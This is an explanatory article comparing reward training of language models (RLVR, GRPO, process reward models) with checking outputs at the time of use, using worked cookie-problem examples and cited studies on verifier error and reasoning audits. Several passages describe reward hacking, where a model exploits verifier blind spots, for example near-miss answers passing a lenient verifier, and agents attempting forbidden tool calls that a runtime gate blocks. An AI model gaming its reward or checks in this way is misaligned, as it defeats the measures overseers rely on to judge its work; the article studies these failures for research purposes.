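# Training-time reward signals and inference-time verification in language model reliability

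## The two mechanisms and what it means for one to replace the other

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from probabilities that depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Because the draw is partly random, the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Developers can address this in two broad ways. They can reward good outputs during training, which changes the weights and therefore affects every later answer. Or they can leave the weights alone, check the model's outputs when somebody uses it, and discard or block any that fail.

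Both mechanisms depend on a *verifier*, which is any program, model or person that judges whether an output, or one step of it, is acceptable. A verifier can be a line of code that compares two numbers or an accountant reading a tax return. Reward training takes a lot of effort once, while checking adds work to every use, so it is natural to hope that a well-trained model no longer needs the check. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the evidence and on what we mean by "reliable" and "replace", which can each mean several things.

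### One problem, four attempts

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. One problem asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. Suppose a model tries this problem four times (the attempts here are invented).

| Steps of the attempt | Answer | Is each step correct so far? (1 = yes) | Reward for the answer |
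|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The trace in the bottom row is nonsense because it adds a number of batches to a number of dozens, but the sum happens to equal the right answer. A *lucky guess* is a correct final answer reached through flawed reasoning.

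### Rewarding the attempts during training

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or end state. For Beth's cookies, a short program extracts the last number from each attempt, compares it with the answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Training that uses a program's check of each output as the reward is called *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

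The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models. It replaced the usual reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to score text, with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) popularized the approach. Its researchers rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed format but did not constrain the reasoning, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit a model. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors.

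A reward of 1 means little by itself. On a problem that the model always solves it carries no news, and on one that the model almost never solves it carries a lot. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore grades on a curve. The algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same question and converts each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

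The four cookie attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. (This divides by the number of attempts, as *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) specifies; some software divides by one fewer.) The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every token in the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To keep the step small, the method caps the credit one update can give for moving the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

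If only one of the four attempts had reached 6, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Some newer variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the original cookie example +0.5 and −0.5.

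The lucky guess gets +1, the same as the valid solution. Whether this matters is one of the main disputes about outcome rewards. A defender can argue that adding batches to dozens fails on almost all other problems, so over thousands of questions the habit earns less reward than correct arithmetic and disappears. This is a good argument when the shortcut usually fails, but it doesn't apply to a shortcut that usually works on the training questions. An outcome reward supports *procedure adherence* (following the required or valid steps, as distinct from reaching the right result) only to the extent that valid steps earn more reward.

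A *process reward* depends on the intermediate steps or actions. The difficulty is finding something to judge them. A calculator can't catch the errors in the table, because every equation is true, including 8 × 10 = 80 and 4 + 2 = 6. The errors are in what the numbers stand for. Researchers have therefore mostly used a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to score each reasoning step. For the PRM in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), people marked the first major mistake in each solution, every step before it counted as correct, and the model learned to predict those labels. This labelling takes a lot of work. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released 800,000 step labels made by hand.

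GRPO also has a process version, which pools the step scores of the whole group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each token then gets the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later ones. If a flawless PRM returns the 1s and 0s in the table, four of the nine steps score 1, so the mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.50. The adjusted score is +1.12 for a correct step and −0.89 for an incorrect one. The opening step of the valid solution gets +3.35. The lucky guess gets −0.89, whereas the outcome reward gave it +1.

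In the attempt that took a dozen for ten, the first step, 4 × 2 = 8, is correct, but its tokens receive 1.12 − 0.89 − 0.89 = −0.67 because the penalties for the later mistakes are added to the step's own reward. So even with step-level rewards, what a step's tokens receive does not always depend on that step alone.

A PRM is also a neural network that makes predictions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes this learned scoring of steps from programmatic checks of steps, which need no labels and make no predictions but are possible only where someone can write down the rule. The distinction matters because of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models, for either outcomes or steps, in its reasoning rewards.

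### Checking the attempts at the time of use

When a customer gives the finished model a problem like Beth's, the model's weights stay fixed. Nobody has an answer key, so the number-matching program used in training can't check the answer. *External verification*, in which something other than the model judges its output at the time of use, therefore needs a verifier that can work without the key.

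For some tasks, a program can check answers exactly. A Sudoku can be hard to complete, but a filled grid is easy to check, and *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to build a collection of training puzzles. Software can be run against tests, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. For word problems, the usual choice is a learned verifier. Cobbe and colleagues made theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each solution by its final answer alone, and training a separate model to predict the label. They pointed out that this method labels lucky guesses as correct. Another option is *self-verification*, in which the model that produced an output also judges it. This is convenient, but a model that mistook a dozen for ten while solving a problem may well repeat the mistake while checking its solution.

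One way to use the verdicts is *best-of-N*, in which the system draws N outputs and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100. A PRM scores each step separately, so the system needs a rule for combining the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. For example, a solution with steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.41. Best-of-N always returns one of the N outputs, even when all of them are bad.

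*Rejection sampling* means drawing outputs until a verifier accepts one. If the verifier accepts a quarter of the attempts, the average wait is four draws; if it accepts one in a hundred, the wait is a hundred. A practical system therefore sets a limit and declines to answer once it reaches it. The arithmetic already gives one way in which training can help a check: a model with more acceptable attempts makes the check cheaper, even if the accepted answers are no better than before. (The same phrase turns up inside training, where developers sample many solutions, keep those with the right answer and train the model further on them. That changes the weights and belongs with the reward methods.)

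Selecting among drafts doesn't help once an output has taken effect. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending payments or cancelling bookings, and a wrong payment moves the money before anyone can compare it with alternatives. For agents, the natural check is a *runtime gate*, a verifier that inspects each action before the system carries it out and can refuse it. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, gives the example of a banking assistant that may transfer money only to a recipient whom the account holder named. The gate checks each proposed tool call against this rule and allows or denies it. Yu identifies two drawbacks. First, a gate adds delay and blocks useful work where the written policy is stricter than the task requires. Second, it doesn't change the model, which keeps attempting the same forbidden calls.

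The verifiers in these schemes can be imperfect, and two rates describe how good they are. A verifier's *true-positive rate* is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. Both depend on what counts as correct. On the four cookie attempts, the answer-matching program makes no errors if correct means "ends in 6". If correct means "validly derived", three attempts are incorrect and the program accepts one of them, so its false-positive rate is one third. A separate quantity, the *verifier gain*, measures how much the user benefits. It is the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of all outputs that are correct.

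### One verifier in both jobs

A verifier can be used in training, at inference, or both. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists two main uses for PRMs: selecting among outputs at inference and supplying rewards in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, adds a third use, measuring how well a robot performs. In Yu's work, the gate that checks the agent also grades its practice runs during training and stays in place afterward.

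Using the same verifier for training and inference saves work, but its faults then affect both. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. If a model learns to produce a particular kind of bad output because the verifier accepts it, the same verifier will not catch that output at inference. And if training succeeds so completely that every output passes, checking with that verifier again improves nothing, whether the outputs are excellent or merely pass. A different verifier that makes different mistakes could still catch some bad outputs at inference.

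### Three meanings of "reliable"

In the everyday sense, a reliable model gets right results on average, for example by solving 90% of some set of problems. That figure depends on the problems as well as the model, and a harder set would lower it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues for looking beyond the average to consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. These properties also describe behaviour over many runs.

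Uesato and colleagues measured whether the procedure was right separately from whether the result was. Alongside the share of wrong final answers, they reported a *trace error rate*, the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one wrong step. They had teaching in mind, where a pupil can learn something false from a solution that reaches the correct answer. For agents, following the procedure can be the main requirement. If an airline's policy allows a cancellation only after the customer confirms, an agent that cancels the right booking without asking has still broken the rule.

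Unlike an average, a *sound verifier* provides a guarantee about each output it accepts. It accepts only outputs that meet its specification, however weak the model that wrote them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a design called Self-Proving Models that separates this guarantee from average performance. The verifier must reject false claims from every possible source, while the model's success at convincing it is averaged over questions. Reward training can raise that average to 99.9%, but a user still cannot tell whether a particular answer is the one in a thousand that fails.

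A sound verifier guarantees only what its specification covers. The calculator from the cookie example is a sound verifier for the specification "every equation is true", and it accepts all four attempts. Proof checkers have the same limit. Gupta and Joshi note that the checker for Lean, a language for formal proofs, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. People must still judge whether that statement captures the intended problem.

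The claim that training has made inference-time verification unnecessary could be true of average results, doubtful for procedure and false for guarantees, all for the same model.

### Substitutes and complements

We can test whether one mechanism replaces the other by running a model with and without a check, both before and after reward training. The numbers below are invented and show the share of delivered answers that are correct.

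| | No check at use | Check at use | Benefit of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| After reward training | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

The check adds 25 points without training and 10 points with it, so training changes the check's benefit by 10 − 25 = −15 points. The check changes training's benefit by the same amount, from 30 points to 15. Two mechanisms are *substitutes* if having one lowers the benefit of adding the other, as here, and *complements* if having one raises that benefit.

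The two mechanisms can also be complements. Suppose the untrained model is so weak that its attempts rarely include anything worth selecting, and a check raises its success rate only from 5% to 8%. After training, the same check raises it from 40% to 70%. The benefit of the check has grown from 3 points to 30, so the difference of differences is +27. If that difference were zero, the benefits of training and checking would add up.

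Two mechanisms can be substitutes without one fully replacing the other. In the table, using both gives the lowest error rate, 10%, and dropping the check after training would double it to 20%. Training would fully replace the check only if the error rate in the bottom row were the same with and without the check.

Whether the two mechanisms are substitutes also depends on how the check's benefit is measured. In the table, the check halves the error rate in both rows, from 50% to 25% and from 20% to 10%. The mechanisms are substitutes when the benefit is measured in percentage points, because the reduction falls from 25 points to 10, but they don't interact when it is measured as the proportion of errors removed, which is half in both rows. An operator who pays for each wrong answer should care about points. The proportion is more informative for someone who wants to know whether the verifier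 still distinguishes good answers from bad ones after training. A better model has fewer errors to remove, so comparisons in points tend to make the mechanisms look like substitutes whenever both work.

Whether training and the gate are substitutes or complements also depends on which outcome goes into the cells. An agent might carry out a forbidden action in 30% of its tasks before training and 5% after, with a sound gate reducing both figures to zero. Training and the gate are then substitutes, because the gate lowers the rate by 30 points without training but only 5 with it, although only the gate removes the last 5%. If the outcome is completed tasks instead, the gate might lower the untrained agent's completion rate by 20 points because it keeps interrupting, but lower the trained agent's by only 2 because that agent seldom meets a refusal. Training makes the gate more worthwhile on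 this measure, so the two are complements.

Filling the table takes four measurements on the same tasks with the same check, and most studies make only two. Studies of reward training usually fill the left-hand column, comparing a model before and after training with no external check, as DeepSeek-AI did in its main comparison. Studies of verifiers usually fill a single row. Lightman and colleagues used one fixed model to write all the solutions at each scale and deliberately did not train it with reinforcement learning, because they were studying the verifier. Both kinds of study usually omit the cell that combines training and checking, which is needed to compute the difference of differences. Borrowing the missing figures from another paper rarely works, because the model, the problems and the number of samples differ as well as the mechanism.

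Uesato and colleagues are an early exception. They tested a prompted model and a version of it trained on final answers, each with and without a learned verifier to choose among 96 samples. Without the verifier, they took a majority vote over the samples, so the comparison measures what a verifier adds to voting, which is less than what it adds to a single answer. They also trained a separate verifier on samples from each version of the model, so the check was not identical for the two versions. Yu tested base and trained agents with the gate off and on. That gate is a fixed program, so it was the same for both agents, but it also supplied the training signal, so the trained agent had already learned from its outputs.

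## What probability theory predicts about combining them

If we make some assumptions about the model and the verifier, we can use probability theory to predict results for the combinations that most studies don't measure. The calculations show when a check should become less useful as a model improves, and why that depends on which verifier supplied the training reward.

### The benefit of a check as the model improves

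Take a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, and a verifier with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f. Of all the model's attempts, a share pt are correct and pass the check, and a share (1 − p)f are incorrect and pass anyway. The verifier gain is therefore

gain = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* as the improvement that rejection sampling approaches as the number of attempts grows without limit. They compared it with real rejection sampling for 144 pairs of models, and it predicted the improvement better with a limit of ten attempts than three.

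The table uses a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

| Correct without the check | Correct with the check | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Odds of being correct, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% | 23.3 | 26% | 0.11, 0.5 |
| 30% | 65.9% | 35.9 | 51% | 0.43, 1.93 |
| 50% | 81.8% | 31.8 | 64% | 1, 4.5 |
| 90% | 97.6% | 7.6 | 76% | 9, 40.5 |

As model accuracy p increases, the gain in points rises and then falls. It peaks where one more point of model accuracy adds exactly one point to the accuracy of the accepted answers. Setting the derivative tf ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)² equal to 1 gives p = √f ÷ (√t + √f), which is about 0.32 here. Training that takes a model from 10% to 30% therefore makes this check more valuable, while training from 50% to 90% makes it less valuable. A more accurate verifier moves the peak to a lower model accuracy, which would be about 0.13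 if f were 0.02.

The check multiplies the odds of being correct, p ÷ (1 − p), by t ÷ f, here 4.5, however good the model is. Whether training and checking are complements or substitutes therefore depends on the scale, even for the same verifier and models. In percentage points, they are complements when the model's accuracy before checking is below 32% and substitutes when it is above. Measured by the share of errors removed, they are complements throughout, and in odds they do not interact. Odds are the best scale for testing whether training has changed the verifier's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the multiplier changes only if t or f changes.

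These figures assume that every question is equally hard. Suppose the model still averages 50%, but solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Resampling until the verifier accepts lifts the easy half to 97.6% and the hard half to 33.3%, so the average rises to 65.5%, not 81.8%. Real questions vary this much. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

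The figures also assume unlimited attempts. Iyengar shows that if a model gets at most N attempts, and returning no answer counts as a failure, the success rate is the unlimited figure times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that an attempt passes. With four attempts, the check adds 27.9 points for the 30% model and 28.5 for the 50% model. When attempts are few, the gain therefore peaks at a higher model accuracy, so training keeps increasing the check's value for longer.

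Even with unlimited attempts, a model that is right 30% of the time cannot exceed 65.9% accuracy with this verifier, so a single answer from a model that is right 70% of the time beats it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which tested models on programming tasks with incomplete unit tests. Several weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with infinite resampling. When the analysis included a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and sometimes zero.

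### Ideal training gives the same outputs as rejection sampling

The discussion so far has assumed that the inference-time check is unrelated to training, but the two are closely related when the same verifier also supplies the training reward.

With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, reward training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If training could reach any distribution over outputs, the best one would be

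π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model produces output y, and r(y) is the output's reward. When the reward is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one. If the verifier accepts 70% of the starting model's outputs, it accepts 86% after ideal training with β = 1, and 99.7% with β = 0.2.

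As β approaches zero, the rejected outputs vanish and the accepted ones keep their relative proportions, which is exactly what rejection sampling from the untrained model produces. Dymetman (2026) calls this limit the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that rejection sampling also reproduces the ideal trained model at larger β if it keeps each output with probability proportional to exp(r ÷ β). With a 0-or-1 reward, that means keeping every accepted output and keeping a rejected one with probability e^(−1/β). *RL's Razor* (2025) describes the training process in similar terms, saying that training on a 0-or-1 reward amounts to repeatedly filtering the model's own outputs and refitting the model to those that pass.

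The limit holds only if the penalty β stays above zero. Dymetman points out that when β is exactly zero, every distribution over accepted outputs is equally good, including one that always gives the same accepted answer.

### When training and checking share a blind spot

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct, and verifier A accepts all of them. Another 30% are errors that A rejects, and the remaining 10% are errors that A accepts.

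| | Correct | Errors A rejects | Errors A accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Trained against A, checked with A, or both | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% |
| The same, then checked with B | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |

Ideal training against A removes the 30% of outputs that A rejects and scales up the rest, so 60 ÷ 70 = 85.7% of the outputs are correct. Checking with A again adds nothing. A is the same program, but its false-positive rate has risen from 25% to 100% because the only errors left are the ones it accepts.

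Verifier B in the bottom row accepts every correct output and rejects errors half the time, whether or not A accepts them. It raises accuracy from 60% to 75% for the starting model and from 85.7% to 92.3% for the trained model. The gain falls from 15 points to 6.6, but B doubles the odds of being correct in both cases, so training against A has not weakened it.

The benefit of combining the two depends on the inference-time verifier rejecting errors that the training-time reward signal accepts, and verifiers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading judge models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

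Asking the same judge repeatedly can lower the achievable accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.7. A majority of three calls accepts correct answers 97.2% of the time and wrong ones 78.4% of the time, so t ÷ f drops from 1.29 to 1.24. Achievable accuracy falls when repeated votes raise false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

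The example also assumes that A makes the same mistake every time it sees a given output. If its mistakes are random, training does much better than a single check because it responds to the average verdict over many attempts, which is t for a correct output and f for an incorrect one. The ideal formula then multiplies the odds of being correct by e^((t − f)/β). With t = 0.9, f = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 1,100, compared with 4.5 for one check. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by modelling GRPO directly. In its model, whenever t exceeds f, random mistakes slow training but the share of incorrect outputs still shrinks toward zero.

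The blind-spot calculation applies to programs more often than the random one, because a test suite with a gap, such as never testing an empty list, makes the same mistake every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked wrong programs that passed naturally incomplete tests during training. Their share stayed flat in two of the three families of runs and declined in the other. The flat results match the prediction for a fixed blind spot, at least over the length of training studied.

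### Where real training departs from the ideal

Training usually stops before every output passes the verifier. In the example above, ideal training with β = 1 would leave 74.0% of outputs correct, and A would still reject 13.6%. Checking with A would then add 11.7 percentage points, compared with 25.7 without training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses repeated rounds of GRPO with a fixed penalty and proves that the success rate settles above the starting model's. The rate also stays below 100%, so the training verifier would still reject some outputs.

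A real model may also be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, nine of which are valid because their first and last symbols match. In the model being trained, the last symbol depends only on the middle one, so the model cannot follow the rule in general. Under a weak penalty, it puts 97% of its probability on one valid sequence and almost none on the other eight.

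This loss of variety limits what later checks can do. Suppose training makes the model give one fixed answer to each question, and 85.7% of those answers are right. Verifier B can still reject half of the wrong ones, but drawing again produces the same wrong answer. As a result, 92.3% of the answers the system delivers are correct, but it solves no more questions than before. B only lets the system decline to answer, which is still valuable where wrong answers are harmful.

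The equivalence covers only questions that training covered, so it can also fail on new kinds of problem. This is probably the best theoretical reason to keep the training verifier in place. If none of the improvement from training carries over, the outputs return to 60%, 30% and 10%, and A again adds its full 25.7 points, provided it works on the new problems. A sound verifier still accepts no violation of its specification, but a learned verifier may lose accuracy along with the model. Neither mechanism can help a model that never produces a correct output, since there is nothing to reward or select.

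In the ideal formula, the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers stays at 10 to 60, but reward hacking can shift a model toward the errors if they are easier to produce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted near misses, and the verifier's false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. If hacking left our example with 40% correct outputs and 60% errors that A accepts, checking with A would still add nothing, but checking with B would add 17 points, compared with 6.6 after ideal training.

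### Learning from verdicts or from worked solutions

Developers can also train a model without verdicts by giving it correct solutions to copy. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that learning from verdicts is better under certain conditions.

In this setting, the copying learner gets n correct reasoning traces from an expert, while the verdict learner instead gets n attempts by the base model, each with a score. An answer may use up to H tokens, and a trace earns one point for each token from the moment it reaches the solution, so quick solutions score higher.

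The proof needs three assumptions. The expert's behaviour must be fairly close to the base model's. The base model's traces must vary widely in how efficiently they reach the solution. And the base model must have at least some fixed chance of producing a trace that scores well above its own average for the problem.

Under these assumptions, any copying method can fall short of the expert by a gap that grows like H ÷ √n in the worst case. For a simple verdict-based method, the gap to the best such expert grows at most like H ÷ n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give 100 and 1 when H = n = 10,000, and 200 and 1 when both are 40,000. The copying method has trouble because all of its examples are correct and it has no information about which ones wasted effort. The verdict-based method has scores for its attempts, so it can favour the better ones. This advantage disappears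 if the base model's traces hardly vary.

The theorem does not show whether training or checking at inference works better. Setlur and colleagues count reinforcement learning and verifier-guided search as the same kind of method because both use verdicts. Their reward also concerns reaching the right answer efficiently. Audits of reasoning traces address the separate question of whether such rewards favour valid reasoning.

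### Checking an output before it is complete

Search can be extremely slow if the verifier sees only finished outputs. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what changes with a *process verifier*, which checks whether each unfinished output can still be completed acceptably.

Their simplest example is a generator that writes D random binary digits when the only acceptable output is all zeros. Rejection sampling on complete strings takes an average of D · 2^D calls to the generator. With a perfect process verifier, the system can redraw each digit until it is zero, which takes an average of 2D calls. For 20 digits, the verifier reduces the average from about 21 million calls to 40.

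Generation can be intractable even when checking a finished output is easy. In the knapsack problem, one must choose items whose weights add up to an exact total. Adding up a proposed selection is trivial, but no known algorithm finds a selection efficiently in every case. The search becomes easy with a perfect process verifier, which can tell whether a partial selection can still lead to the total. An algorithm can then go through the items one at a time, try including and excluding each, and keep a choice that the verifier accepts.

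However, this verifier would have to determine whether a partial selection can be completed, which is itself a knapsack problem. The theorem moves the difficulty into the verifier, so it helps only where someone has a good process verifier or can train one.

Step-by-step checking also breaks the equivalence with ideal training, because it can change how often each acceptable output appears. Suppose a model generates two binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every string except 11 is acceptable. Rejection sampling returns 00, 01 and 10 equally often. Checking one digit at a time returns 10 half the time and 00 and 01 a quarter of the time each, because 10 is the only acceptable string that starts with 1.

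Small errors in a process verifier can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the verifier slightly overrates one harmless symbol. The resulting distortion grows with the square root of the output's length, so a bias that is negligible over 100 steps can dominate over 10,000. They propose an algorithm that sometimes erases recent steps and tries again, and prove that it avoids this growth for a broad class of verifier errors.

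### A cost paid once and a cost paid on every query

When training and checking would give equally good answers, the choice between them can depend on cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs 1 cent, a check costs 0.5 cents, and training against A costs $10,000. In the blind-spot example, A accepts 70% of the untrained model's outputs, so rejection sampling costs 1.5 ÷ 0.7 = 2.14 cents per answer. The ideally trained model reaches the same 85.7% accuracy for 1 cent, so training pays for itself after 875,000 queries. If A accepted only one output in a hundred, each checked answer would cost $1.50, and training that made every output pass would pay for itself after about 6,700 queries.

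Adding B after training raises the cost per answer from 1 cent to 1.62 cents, including the extra draws, and cuts the error rate from 14.3% to 7.7%. This is about 9 cents per avoided error, so checking is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than that. The number of queries doesn't affect this figure, though it does determine whether training is worthwhile.

Another way to compare the mechanisms is to count the samples an untrained model needs to match a trained one. If the untrained model is right 30% of the time, a perfect selector needs five samples to beat a trained model that is right 80% of the time. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, picking at random among the accepted answers never reaches 80%, because its accuracy can't exceed 65.9%. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) makes this comparison for image generators, and calculates the expected accuracy of best-of-N exactly so that the result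 doesn't depend on one lucky draw.

Fixed rules for allocating a checking budget do not work well across all settings. Iyengar compared rules such as always using the strongest model with a method that estimates p, t and f from a small labelled sample. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, while the method's choices were within 0.8 points of the best.

### What theory leaves to measurement

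These calculations take t and f as given, but real verifiers differ enormously. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements in which a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 2.5.

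The effect of training on these rates is even harder to determine. Gupta and Joshi also report that one verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged became stronger. If its true-positive rate had stayed at 0.9, its multiplier would have dropped from 2.8 to 1.1. Iyengar found on three sets of programming tasks that verifiers accept a larger share of a stronger model's errors, although for verifiers that output a score, this resulted from how the acceptance threshold was set.

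Both findings compare models of different strength and do not follow one model through training against a particular verifier. The two mechanisms are substitutes, even on the odds scale, if training makes the remaining errors harder for the verifier to detect, but they are complements if it removes subtle errors and leaves obvious ones. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring t and f on the same tasks before and after training.

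## Audits of reasoning in models rewarded for right answers

Outcome rewards also credit lucky guesses, so researchers who want to know whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produces sound reasoning steps have to read the trained models' reasoning traces or have another model read them. Much of this work grew out of a dispute about whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

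### New solutions or faster ones

*Pass@K* is the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. It equals the success rate of best-of-K with a perfect verifier, so it also shows how much a check could get out of a model. Researchers estimate it from a larger sample. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, then

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Two of the four cookie attempts end in 6, so Pass@1 is 50% and Pass@2 is 83%.

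Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by rewarding right answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

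A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a trained model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the others, while its base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems and never solves the other 10. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model's Pass@1 is 4.5%, but its Pass@22 is 61% and its Pass@100 is 89%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already produce, and that the model loses the ability to produce some others. If so, a perfect verifier with a large sampling budget would do better with the base model. But real verifiers accept some wrong answers, and the base model produces many more wrong answers.

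A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read every trace that reached the right answer on the hardest problems each model solved, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains few of these successes, but the samples are tiny. A problem counted if it had even one sound trace, so the figures don't measure how many of the right answers came from sound reasoning.

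### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that guessing matters a great deal on hard problems with simple answers, such as those on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In one of their examples, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model called the rhombus a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still got the correct answer, 480.

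Their metric, *CoT-Pass@K*, uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) Only one cookie attempt meets both conditions, so the figure falls from 50% to 25% for one attempt and from 83% to 50% for two.

Reading hundreds of thousands of traces by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to judge each trace three times. They reported separate results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times.

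DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on the answers to 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary Pass@K, the base model again caught up with the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage was smaller on two easier sets, which the base model could already solve with enough attempts, and absent on Minerva. A smaller model that had first learned from a stronger model's traces showed no clear gain on AIME at large K either. In the first version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had said the improvement held for all values of K. The later results support a narrower claim about one trained model on hard competition problems.

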